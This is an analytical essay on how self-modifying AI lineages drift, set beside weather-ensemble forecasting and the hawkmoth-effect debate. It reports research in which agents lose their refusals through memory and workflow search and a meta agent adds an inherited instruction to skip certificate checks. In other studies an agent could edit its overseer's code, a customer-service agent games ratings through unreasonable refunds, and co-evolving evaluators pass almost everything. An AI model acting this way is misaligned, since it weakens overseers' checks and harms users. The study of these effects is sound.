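This counts against using the formula for the predictability horizon here, because the formula needs a steady growth rate and these curves did not show one. Under the formula, the effect of a nudge a thousand times smaller would also lag ten doublings behind, but in these runs the smaller nudge produced nearly the same curve. We therefore can't calculate from these runs how precisely a network's weights must be set to make its training predictable for a given time.

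Despite this result, training may still be sensitive to small differences. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that sensitive dependence does not require a positive Lyapunov exponent, because finite differences can grow quickly over a short period without following the long-run average rate that the exponent measures.

Small differences also grow exponentially in some networks. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) trained a network of about 50,000 weights to read handwritten digits, using all the training images at every step to remove randomness. They changed each weight by at most 10^-8. At certain learning rates, the gap between the original and altered networks grew exponentially at first and then levelled off. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial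 neural networks* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of network, found that this sensitivity appears above a threshold learning rate and that training is most efficient near the rate at which almost all starting weights show it. Developers who want fast training therefore have a reason to use learning rates near the sensitive range.

Perhaps the strongest challenge to predictability comes from Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, who trained about half a million networks. They asked how often two starts that differ by at most ε lead to different outcomes, and fitted the answer with

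f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

If φ is 1, halving the difference halves the chance of different outcomes. In a network with four weights, φ was 0.08, so halving that chance required a difference almost ten thousand times smaller. In a larger image-recognition network, where the outcome was which neurons dropped out of use during training, φ was indistinguishable from zero as the difference varied over ten orders of magnitude. Even changing the last binary digit of the starting weights led to a different outcome about 48% of the time.

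Ly and Gong attribute this to riddled basins. In a riddled basin, every starting point that leads to one attractor has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. This makes prediction harder than it is for chaotic weather, because runs that separate differ even in their long-term behavior. Ly and Gong showed that the four-weight network meets the theoretical conditions for riddling. For the larger networks, they found only behavior consistent with riddling, though it appeared across many designs.

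The effect on behaviour was smaller than the effect on weights. Two copies of the larger network gave different answers for about 2.9% of images, however small the initial difference. Lower learning rates made the outcomes reproducible but worsened the networks' performance in most of the set-ups that Ly and Gong tested.

### Similar scores and different answers

A claim about honesty depends on whether separate runs produce models that behave alike. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The ten models of each size learned from the same text but differed in their starting weights and in the order and grouping of that text. Their accuracy was generally consistent, and they passed through the same stages of learning at about the same time. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were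 models of the largest size, and their loss jumped suddenly during training.

The models agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If each question has four options and each model picks them equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably because these models are small and get many questions wrong, which gives them many ways to differ.

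Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models from this collection gave to every possible next word. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all words. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. The differences between seeds went through four phases:

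| Training steps | What the models predict | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All words about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Words according to how common they are | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Words that depend on the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 to the end | The same, with growing accuracy | Falls slowly in larger models |

The models got better at predicting text throughout training, even while they were becoming less alike, as each approached the same target in a different way. The larger models later converged faster. The smallest hardly converged, and ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

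Agreement also depended on the word. Models trained from different seeds gave similar probabilities to frequent words and to grammatical words such as "the", but they disagreed more about rare words at the end of training than at the start. If the same is true of honesty, a test of ordinary questions will overstate how well honesty carries over from one run to the next. The failures that matter most to a lineage may come in unusual situations, such as when a model finds that it can edit its own test.

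In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models that already refused many harmful requests, using only harmless questions and answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. The models also chose their answers partly at random in this test, which added to the gap.

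Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the direction of the change was predictable even though its size depended on the seed. Fraser and colleagues then trained one of the models on answers it had written itself instead of the human-written ones. This did far less damage, and for one of the two sets of questions it made the model slightly safer at first. The result is mildly encouraging for systems that produce their own training data, but it covers only one generation.

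### Hidden differences that later training reveals

Two models can also pass the same tests and then respond differently to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained language model with a billion weights. They trained each copy on a further 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about 1% of what the model had already been trained on. For example, one copy was trained on ordinary web pages and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all six the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the six copies scored within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction-following and general ability.

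Lu and colleagues next trained all six to prefer the more helpful of two answers, which made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy, which had not refused more often before this training. The gap also appeared when they replaced this stage with training on an arithmetic task. The two copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

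The order of the data also mattered. A model trained on the safety text and then on 500 million tokens of web text later lost an average of 35.9 points across three tests, compared with 20.9 when the order was reversed.

A smaller difference in the data had a smaller effect, which distinguishes this from the butterfly effect. When the safety text made up 1% of the earlier training, it prevented a loss of about nine points. At 0.1% it prevented a loss of about three, and at 0.0125% only half a point. The benefit was also narrower than a general gain in safety, because the safety copy refused more harmless requests too, and the copies differed little on a separate measure of how harmful their answers were.

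The experiment shows a weakness in any guarantee that relies on testing each model before it builds the next. A test score g(x) reduces the full state x to a single number, so two states x and y can have the same score, g(x) = g(y), but very different scores one round later, g(F(x)) and g(F(y)). To predict the next round, a developer would need a test that also measures how the model will respond to further training, or a record of how it was trained.

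It is unclear how long such hidden differences last. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports experiments in which pairs of networks learned first from different data and then from the same data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal representations still differed after 50,000 further updates on the shared data. This does not show whether the remaining difference would ever affect behaviour.

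Later training can also affect a model's behavior more than its starting point does. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared which answers models changed when a user disagreed, using models with the same pre-trained base and between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Models with the same base changed their answers to different questions when their later training differed. An intermediate version from a model's own later training was the best predictor of which answers the final model would change, and the base was the worst.

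### From one run to a chain of runs

None of these experiments followed a lineage. A simple rule shows what is missing. Let e(t) be the number of percentage points by which the share of misleading answers in model t differs from its expected value, and suppose that

e(t+1) = a × e(t) + a random change of typical size s

Repeating one training run with different seeds gives an estimate of s but not of a, the fraction of a deviation that each model passes on to its successor. Over many rounds, a matters much more than s.

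Suppose s is 0.1 percentage points. If a is 0.5, most deviations soon fade, and the thousandth model typically differs from the expected value by 0.12 points. If a is 1, each model inherits the whole deviation and adds its own, so the typical difference after a thousand rounds is about 3.2 points. If a is 1.01, the formula gives more than 10,000 points, which is impossible for a percentage, so the lineage must have left the range where the rule applies long before then. In a single round, the three lineages would look almost the same.

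Measuring *a* requires at least two consecutive rounds, with parents that differ by a known amount. Lu and colleagues came close by following several copies through two stages of training. The copies had almost the same refusal rate after the first stage but very different rates after the second, so a single number may not be enough to describe what a successor inherits from its parent.

The answer probably also depends on how each round produces the next model. If each model trains its successor from new random weights, every round repeats the sensitive early phase of training, and the successor inherits only what reaches it through data, code and grading. If each round fine-tunes the previous model, the successor starts from the more stable condition that Kwok and colleagues found in pre-trained networks, but it also inherits any hidden differences.

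In all these experiments, people also chose the training procedure, but a self-modifying system could change it. For example, if a model raised the learning rate to train its successor faster, small differences that would have faded at the old rate might grow.

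## What has happened to AI systems over successive rounds of change

Researchers have to observe at least two consecutive rounds to learn how much of a deviation one model passes on to the next. A growing number of studies do this, mostly with agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools and work through a task in many steps. In most of these agents, the model's weights stay fixed and the parts around the model change, such as its code, instructions, memory or tools. In some studies, a fixed procedure written by people produces every change, while in others the changed agent also writes the next change.

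### Agents that rewrite their own code

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent called SICA edit its own program. In each round, the best agent so far reads the records of all earlier agents, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code. The new agent then takes a set of programming tests. A formula determines which agent counts as the best:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / 10 dollars) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

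Cost and time are measured per problem, and an agent that runs out of time on a problem gets half marks for it. The formula does not include safety or honesty, and Robeyns and colleagues measured neither, though they note that safety tests could be added to the set.

Over 15 edits, the share of problems solved in a fixed sample of 50 real software tasks rose unevenly from 17% to 51%. It was 38% after the fourth edit, 27% after the eighth, 44% after the twelfth and 27% after the thirteenth, then peaked at 53% after the fourteenth. With only 50 tasks, a score of 44% has a standard error of about seven points, so some of this variation is noise. Much of the early gain came from faster file editing, which helped because the agent had five minutes per problem. Later systems have scored much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one that solved 78.3% of a 60-task sample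 from the same benchmark.

The poor thirteenth edit did no lasting damage, because each new edit starts from the best agent in the archive, not the latest one. The line from the first agent to the last may therefore contain fewer than 15 edits. But Robeyns and colleagues noticed that early ideas still shaped later ones, and a poor first idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often led to poor suggestions afterwards. They also gave SICA an overseer, a language model that checks on the agent about every 30 seconds and can cancel its work, but SICA could edit the overseer's code.

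Pu and colleagues note that the SICA experiment did not include a fixed improver for comparison, so its results do not show whether a revised improver writes better edits than the original would have. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Hyperagents*. Their program combines a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which can edit the whole program, including itself. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which program to modify next stayed fixed.

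Over 100 iterations, the program worked simultaneously on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward function for training a simulated robot. Across five runs, the median test score rose from 0 to 0.71 on paper prediction and from 0.06 to 0.37 on reward writing. The first gain is overstated, because the original program scored 0 for failing to give its answers in the required format. When the original meta agent made all the edits, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21, so revising the meta agent led to better edits later.

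A second comparison is more relevant to long lineages. The full system keeps every program in an archive and can branch from any of them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which each new program replaced its predecessor, as when each model builds the next and is then retired. This version's median scores were 0 and 0.12, so most of the full system's progress depended on being able to return to earlier programs. Because the full system branches, the path from the first program to the best one may be much shorter than 100 edits, even after 100 iterations.

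Skill at making improvements carried over to new tasks. Meta agents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks produced much better programs for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics, whereas the original meta agent made no progress on this task in 50 iterations.

In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) that Pu and colleagues describe, a Hyperagents system also passed on a harmful habit. Some of its tasks involved websites whose security certificates, which prove a site's identity, would fail the normal check, so the meta agent added a standing instruction to skip the check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. They continued to do so after further evolution on a benchmark without the faulty certificates, probably because skipping the check didn't lower their scores. Selection on test scores does little to preserve or restore a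 property that the tests don't measure.

### What experience does to safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues measured safety directly in agents that changed themselves by a fixed procedure (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025). One coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and stored the strategies it learned in its memory. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. The share of these requests that it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Instructing the agent to treat the memories as reference material and decide independently raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

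Shao and colleagues also let a search program rearrange the steps in which a model answers coding questions. The search rewarded only coding performance, and after 20 iterations the refusal rate for malicious requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the winning arrangement, which looked harmless, the model wrote three answers and then combined them or chose among them. This last step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which can be the most dangerous one when the request is malicious.

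An agent might also fail a later safety test by chance or because the test is hard. To separate these explanations from the effects of self-modification, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each changing agent with an unchanged copy. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each changing agent worked through five ordinary tasks, during which it could rewrite either its instructions, its handling of memory or its tools. The researchers then prevented further changes and gave it five new tasks that it could complete safely, but in which a habit from the earlier tasks might do harm. For example, an assistant that had learned to combine all available records for a medical appointment might later do the same in a reply to an employer.

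The changed agents failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, while their unchanged copies failed none. This gap is much larger than one should expect in normal use, because Das and colleagues began with tests that the unchanged agent passed, then reworded them up to five times to find versions that only the changed agent failed. In a fairer comparison that includes every version they tried, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one failed in 242. Self-modification therefore made failures more common overall, but some changes may also have prevented failures.

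The changes did improve performance in the trajectories that the search selected, where the changed agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks while their twins completed 35.7%. Changes to tools were the most dangerous, leading to failures in 55.8% of those tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. A mistake like this recurs whenever the agent uses the tool, even if the agent's reasoning at the time looks harmless.

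Safety can also improve. In one of the studies that Pu and colleagues review, memories of completed tasks made a web-browsing agent more inclined to act unsafely, while memories of refusals made it safer but also led it to refuse legitimate requests. Another system, ReSI, adopts a new version only if it is safer and still helps with harmless requests. Each of the four models tested completed one to three such rounds. Whether safety improves or declines seems to depend on what the process rewards and stores, which designers can influence, at least for a few rounds.

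### Settling, steady drift and sudden loss

Before-and-after figures do not show how a property changed in between, and forecasts for later rounds depend on this. The same overall drop could come from a property that has levelled off and may stay where it is, or from one that is still falling and may keep falling.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026, *SAHOO*) asked a language model with eight billion parameters to improve its answers to 189 tasks, in up to 20 cycles per task. A "goal drift index" measured how far each new answer differed from the first in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical distribution. The index rose at first, then levelled off by the third to fifth cycle, at about 0.35 for code and mathematics and slightly higher for questions that test truthfulness. The answers broke none of the set rules in code or mathematics, but there were 170 violations in the truthfulness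 tasks, more than half of them fabrications.

This is weak evidence that self-modifying systems settle, even though it looks like a trajectory approaching an attractor. In each cycle, the model revised its answers using prompts built from feedback on the previous attempt, and the paper describes no training of the model's weights. A run also stopped if its index rose above a limit, which partly explains the low values. Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without their safeguards. The index also counts every departure from the first answer as drift, even a change from a wrong answer to a right one.

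The paper's figures for convergence, meaning that quality had stopped changing, contradict each other, so it is unclear how many tasks converged. The main text gives the share as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and the results table gives 91.0%. The 27.5% figure appears next to a count of 173 out of 189, which is 91.5%. The paper also reports a total of 3,780 cycles, which is exactly 20 per task, although tasks that converged were supposed to stop early.

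In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues had SICA try to improve itself on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, but its scores hardly rose. One of the models inside the agent could already answer 87% of the mathematics questions and 79% of the science questions on its own, which left little room for better code to raise the scores. Frozen weights thus limit how far such an agent can change. Robeyns and colleagues expect the risks to be higher in systems that also update their weights.

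*Steady drift.* Drift is gradual, unintended change. Shao and colleagues observed it in two models that updated their weights by inventing programming problems, trying to solve them and learning from the results. The researchers tested each model on a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps during 200 steps of training, and the share of safe responses trended downward. Safety declined even when the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly unsafe. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

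*Sudden loss.* Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past conversations and customer ratings. The simulation ran for 100 rounds, with ten test requests after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable through round 50 but had collapsed at round 60, so a simulation stopped at round 50 would have missed the problem. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between those two tests and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This is a plausible cause of the collapse, but this was one scenario with one model, and with only ten test requests, a single answer moves the result by ten percentage points.

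A short record can also make settling look like steady drift. Suppose that a property x approaches a final value x*, and that each round preserves a fraction a of the remaining distance:

x(t) = x* + (x(0) − x*) × a^t

If a is 0.99, the property covers only 14% of the distance in the first 15 rounds, along a nearly straight line, and takes about 300 rounds to cover 95%. The safety decline over 200 training steps could be the early part of such a curve. If so, it would eventually stop, but the data do not show at what level.

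### When the evaluator changes too

Researchers could detect all these patterns only because they kept the test fixed. In *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026), which Pu and colleagues summarise, an agent's skills evolved together with the program that scored them. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points for scoring, the evaluator for written reports began to pass almost everything. The agent's skills improved on a separate score over the same period, but the evaluator would have given the agent the same good marks if its skills had got worse. Pu and colleagues also cite a case in which AI-written code reviews became more favourable while the code deteriorated, and another in which a model that set problems and a model that solved them agreed more and more often on wrong answers.

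An evaluator can also improve as it changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that replaces its evaluators at intervals while the agents they judge evolve. The system's final grader of mathematical proofs was more accurate than graders from systems with a fixed evaluator, and finding it cost a third as much. The same process corrected a bias in an AI reviewer of research papers. Whenever a new reviewer took over, the system collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), an agent and its evaluator changed together for three rounds, and freezing the evaluator's instructions lowered the average score on one benchmark by 1.6 points.

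These results are compatible with the failure in *Who Grades the Grader?*, because in both successful cases something outside the loop stayed the same. The benchmark for the proof graders uses marks from human experts, and in *Verify by Doing* the evaluator could change its checks but not the task's requirements. A changing evaluator is therefore not necessarily a problem, as long as the lineage cannot also change the standard the evaluator has to meet.

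### How long the observed sequences are

Pu and colleagues list two further studies. In *Agent Plasticity*, agents that played chess, Go and other games passed on tools, skills and notes for 20 or 40 rounds under a fixed procedure. In MASS, a model updated its own weights and then served as worker, optimiser and evaluator in the next cycle, but the study ran for only two cycles.

| System | What changes | Is the improver revised? | Length | What researchers measured |
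|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Code, prompts and tools | Yes | 15 edits | Coding scores, cost and time |
| Hyperagents | Code of the task agent and meta agent | Yes | 100 iterations, with branching | Task scores |
| MASS | Weights and workflow | Yes | 2 cycles | Task scores |
| Agent Plasticity | Tools, skills and notes | No | 20 or 40 rounds | Task scores and cost |
| Verify by Doing | Instructions and skills of agent and evaluator | Evaluator only | 3 rounds | Task scores |
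| Self-trained coding models | Weights | No, but the model sets its own problems | 200 training steps | Safe responses |
| Customer-service agent | Memory | No | 100 conversations | Unsafe responses |
| Coding agent with memory | Memory | No | 3 rounds | Refusals |
| Workflow search | Order of steps | No | 20 iterations | Refusals |
| SEABench assistants | Instructions, memory or tools | No | 5 tasks | Safety failures |
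| SAHOO | Answers | No | Up to 20 cycles | Quality, drift and rule violations |

The table gives lengths in different units, and Pu and colleagues warn against comparing them as if they measured long-term retention. One SICA edit could take an hour and alter any part of the agent, while one round for the customer-service agent was a single simulated conversation. The largest number, 200, counts training steps, which are far smaller than rounds. Every safety result in the table comes from a system with a fixed improver.

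If one lineage stayed honest through 100 full rounds, that record would support only a weak guarantee. At 95% confidence, it would still be compatible with a constant, independent risk of up to 3% per round, and at a 3% risk the lineage would almost certainly lose its honesty within a thousand rounds. No published sequence has yet run for even 100 full rounds with a safety property measured throughout.

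## Ensembles and model error

A single lineage shows only one of the outcomes that were possible at its start. Weather forecasters had the same problem with single forecasts, so they turned to ensembles, which are sets of many runs from slightly different starting states or rules. AI developers could copy the method, but all the runs may share the same mistake, a weakness that philosophers and forecasters still argue about.

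### From one forecast to many

ECMWF's first forecasts, issued in 1979, included no estimate of their own uncertainty. Palmer explains in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2018) that the two-week limit on forecasts is an average, and that on some days small errors grow so fast that a forecast fails long before it. A single best guess can therefore fail badly even within the limit, contrary to a common view at the time. That view also held that better models would gradually get rid of such failures, but a finer model may even make them worse, because it represents the underlying instability better.

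The best-known British example is the storm of October 1987, which forecasters still had not predicted hours before it struck southern England. Some researchers hoped to predict how accurate each forecast would be. Palmer points out that this would have been little help in 1987, because people needed to know which other outcomes were possible, including hurricane-force gusts, and not only that the forecast of a calm day might be wrong.

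The theory for this already existed. Epstein (1969), in *Stochastic dynamic prediction*, kept the laws of the atmosphere deterministic but described the starting state by probabilities. If φ is the probability density over all possible states X, it obeys

∂φ/∂t + ∇·(φ dX/dt) = 0

This is the equation for the density of a flowing fluid, since probability moves around as the states evolve but none appears or disappears. Solving it takes far too much computation even for a simple model, so Epstein tracked only the average of each variable and the covariances, which measure how the variables vary together. *Ensemble forecasting* (2006), a course chapter on the method's early history, reports that he checked this shortcut on a three-variable model against 500 separate runs, and the results agreed well for several simulated days. But a model with N variables needs N + N(N+1)/2 equations to track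 the averages and covariances, which is nine for three variables and about 500 billion for a million.

Cecil Leith proposed in 1974 that forecasters simply run a small random sample of starting states. His argument for why a few runs are enough is short. Let U be the variance of the weather around its long-run average. Far ahead, a single forecast and the real weather are unrelated, and each departs from the average with variance U, so the forecast's squared error is 2U. A forecaster who always predicted average weather would have an error of only U. The mean of m runs has an error of

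(1 + 1/m) U

With eight runs this is 1.125U, which removes most of the penalty, and Leith thought eight could be enough to estimate the mean. Estimating the forecast's likely error takes more runs.

The disagreement among the runs can help predict how long a forecast will stay accurate. *Ensemble forecasting* describes a 1983 simulation study in which the error of a single forecast began to grow quickly after anywhere from 5 to 20 days. The study used the ensemble's spread to predict when the error would cross a set threshold. The correlation between the predicted and actual times was 0.68 when the runs had randomly disturbed starts, and 0.79 when the ensemble combined the latest forecast with several older ones.

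In November 1985, the British Met Office began what Palmer believes was the first real-time ensemble of this kind. It made monthly forecasts from seven runs, which started from estimates of the weather taken 12 hours apart. This method limits the ensemble's size, because with 30 members the oldest would start from weather two weeks out of date.

### Reading and checking the probabilities

An ensemble forecast now works roughly as follows:

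1. Estimate the current state and how wrong the estimate might be.
2. Create many starting states that differ by about that much.
3. Run the model from each of them.
4. Count the members in which an event happens. If it rains in 15 of 50, the forecast chance of rain is 30%.
5. Compare many such forecasts with what happened.

The second step is harder than it sounds. When ECMWF's Tony Hollingsworth added random noise to the starting state, the model damped the noise instead of amplifying it. The centre later used singular vectors, the patterns of disturbance that grow fastest over a chosen period. Random changes to an AI model's weights might similarly mislead researchers by fading even when a different change of the same size would grow.

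The number of members limits how well an ensemble can estimate probabilities. Palmer puts the minimum at about 30, particularly for extreme events. If an event has a 10% chance, an ensemble of seven will miss it entirely 48% of the time, and one of 30 about 4% of the time.

The last step tests calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Testing this requires many days, and even over 100 separate days with a 30% forecast of rain, anything from about 21 to 39 rainy days is compatible with good calibration.

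Another check is how often the observed value falls outside the ensemble's range. If the observation is statistically like one more member, this should happen with probability 2/(m+1) for m members, or about 4% for 50. If it happens on 20% of days, the members are too alike and the forecasts are overconfident. Palmer writes that this problem has persisted in ensemble forecasting since Hollingsworth's experiment.

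A useful ensemble is calibrated and also gives different probabilities on different days. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

### What the members have in common

In an initial-condition ensemble, all members follow the same rules and only their starting states differ. One example is the CESM Large Ensemble, a set of climate simulations with the Community Earth System Model. Its members initially differ only in air temperature, by amounts about as small as a computer's rounding errors, but this is enough to give each member its own sequence of weather. If a region later warms faster in one member than in another, the difference comes from the climate's natural variability, since the model and its inputs are the same. All members share the model's response to those inputs,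 including forced climate change, and that response may be wrong in all of them.

A perturbed-parameter ensemble also varies numbers inside the model that nobody knows exactly, such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. This covers more of the uncertainty, but if the equations have the wrong form, no choice of numbers makes the model right. A multi-model ensemble combines models that different groups built with different equations and simplifications. Its members are not a random sample of all possible models, so the share that predict an outcome is a poor estimate of its probability.

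Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck the New York area in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble predicted the landfall very accurately, while the ensemble of the American forecasting centre NCEP predicted that the storm would head out to sea. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) uses the case to show that differences between models can matter more than uncertainty about the starting state. Someone who had only the American ensemble could have added more runs to it without learning of the danger.

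### Whether small model errors ruin probabilities

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that even a tiny model error, a mismatch between the forecaster's rules and the real ones, can make an ensemble's probabilities worse than useless. Their example is a fish population x, measured as a fraction of the most that a pond can hold. A forecaster uses the familiar chaotic map x → 4x(1 − x). The true rule is slightly different and simplifies to

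x → 4u − 0.08u(1 − 4u), where u = x(1 − x)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 after one step. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting values through both. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four steps, but hardly at all after eight. The forecaster therefore gave high probabilities to things that did not happen and almost none to what did. Frigg and colleagues repeated the test 2,048 times with other starts. After eight steps, the probabilities were about right in only a quarter of cases and about as bad as in the first example in almost half.

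Forecasts that look good can also lead to financial losses. Frigg and colleagues imagined that the forecaster opens a casino and sets the odds from four-step forecasts. Nine gamblers with no extra knowledge each bet a tenth of their money on outcomes whose probability fell within a certain band. Over 2,500 rounds, seven of them increased their money at least tenfold. In a repeat with 2,048 casinos, each starting with a million pounds, most failed within a few rounds and the last failed after 40.

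The eight-step failure comes from ordinary sensitive dependence. The map doubles small errors on average, so an error of 0.005 in the first step grows to about 0.64 by the eighth. If the starting values had been spread over a range of 0.005 or more, the ensemble would also have covered most of the possible values by then. Its forecast would have been vague, which is much less dangerous than the confident, wrong forecast produced by an ensemble narrower than the error in its rule. Forecasters can widen an ensemble by adding random terms to the model, as ECMWF does, but they need some idea of how large the model error is.

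Erica Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect, after a better-camouflaged relative of the butterfly. Thompson and Smith explain in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that nearly correct equations do not ensure a nearly correct forecast. Smith (2018) concludes in *Diffusion, Deviation and Divergence* that model error prevents reliable probability forecasts, much as chaos prevented exact forecasts. He still thinks that simulations can provide earlier warnings of dangerous events.

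One contrived map proves little about models in general, so Frigg and colleagues extended the argument using structural stability. A rule is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar rule produces the same overall pattern of trajectories, meaning that one pattern can be stretched into the other without tearing. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some rules have no structurally stable rule near them. Frigg and colleagues therefore want anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model to argue that the model is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they know of no rigorous proof that instability makes probabilities diverge as they do in the fish pond example, and they call theirs a plausibility argument.

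Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have disputed both the example and the generalisation. In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) describe the case as an argument by analogy and most of its claims as overstated. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) argue that the analogy does not hold for many of the models scientists use for prediction.

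Nabergall and colleagues give the most mathematical reply. A rule loses its structural stability if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains even one troublesome rule. Structural instability therefore doesn't show how common such rules are, how large the resulting errors get or how fast they grow. The solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict it very well. The standard definition also doesn't cover the fish map, because it applies only to rules that can be run backwards. In the fish map, both 0.3 and 0.7 lead to 0.84, so nobody can work out the previous value from the present one.

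They also deny that the two fish rules are close in any useful sense. Take any bounded rule g and mix a very small amount of it into the original rule f:

x → ηf(x) + δg(x)

If η is close enough to 1 and δ close enough to 0, the result after one step is as close to f as one likes, whatever g is. So the rules near f include some that soon diverge from it and others that never do. Which of these a real modelling mistake resembles depends on the subject being modelled. A mistake in another paper by Frigg's group illustrates the same point. The group printed a slightly altered version of the true rule and gave its largest one-step error as 0.005 again, when it was 0.04.

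The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nabergall and colleagues accept that changes to a model can have drastic effects. For example, climate models without the chemistry of polar clouds would never have produced the ozone hole, however many starting states one tried. They also say that model error is the main source of growing error in weather forecasts. But because climate scientists find that most small changes to their models do little, Nabergall and colleagues want evidence for each case. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms and claim that if a model is structurally unstable, model error limits its probability forecasts in principle. This claim is narrower than the one from 2014, which covered any nonlinear model with the slightest error.

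Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, takes the sensible middle position that demanding proof of structural stability is hopeless and might disqualify most climate models, but that scientists can check whether a particular prediction holds under changes to the model that are plausible for the purpose. Lam also cites a finding that, for average surface temperatures over a decade, differences between models tend to outweigh natural variability as forecasts reach further ahead.

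Winsberg and his co-authors make the stronger case about models in general, but their reassurance applies less well to self-modification. Physics excludes most of the strange rules near a good climate model. In a self-modifying lineage, each round can choose a new rule, and it does so by some score rather than at random. Even though most small changes are harmless, the process can favour a harmful one, as when the Hyperagents system kept an instruction to skip security checks.

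### A good fit does not locate the fault

A forecast can fail because the starting state was wrong, the model was wrong, or both. Vonich and Hakim had earlier cut GraphCast's ten-day errors by adjusting only its starting states. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they asked what happens if one adjusts the model instead.

They used low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of retraining that researchers developed for language models. It leaves each large matrix of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

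W′ = W + cBA

Only B and A change during training, and c is a fixed scale. For each of 36 dates in 2017, the researchers fitted ten days of known weather by correcting the starting conditions, the model or both. Correcting only the starting conditions reduced GraphCast's forecast loss by 79%, correcting only the model reduced it by 76%, and correcting both reduced it by 80%. In a further test, they allowed both corrections but penalised one more heavily than the other. Across the range of penalties, the average error in a standard measure of the large-scale weather fell by 74% to 80%. The quality of the fit therefore gave almost no information about which part had been wrong.

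They then added a second model, Pangu-Weather, as a check. The search could change the starting state only if the change improved both models' forecasts. If a change helped only GraphCast, the search could adjust GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the average reduction in error when each model used only the corrected starting state.

| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
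| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models shrank from 64% to 10% (the 64% differs slightly from the table because of rounding). The new starting states and new weights together still reduced GraphCast's error by 75%, so it lost little overall. More than half of the apparent improvement in the starting state therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

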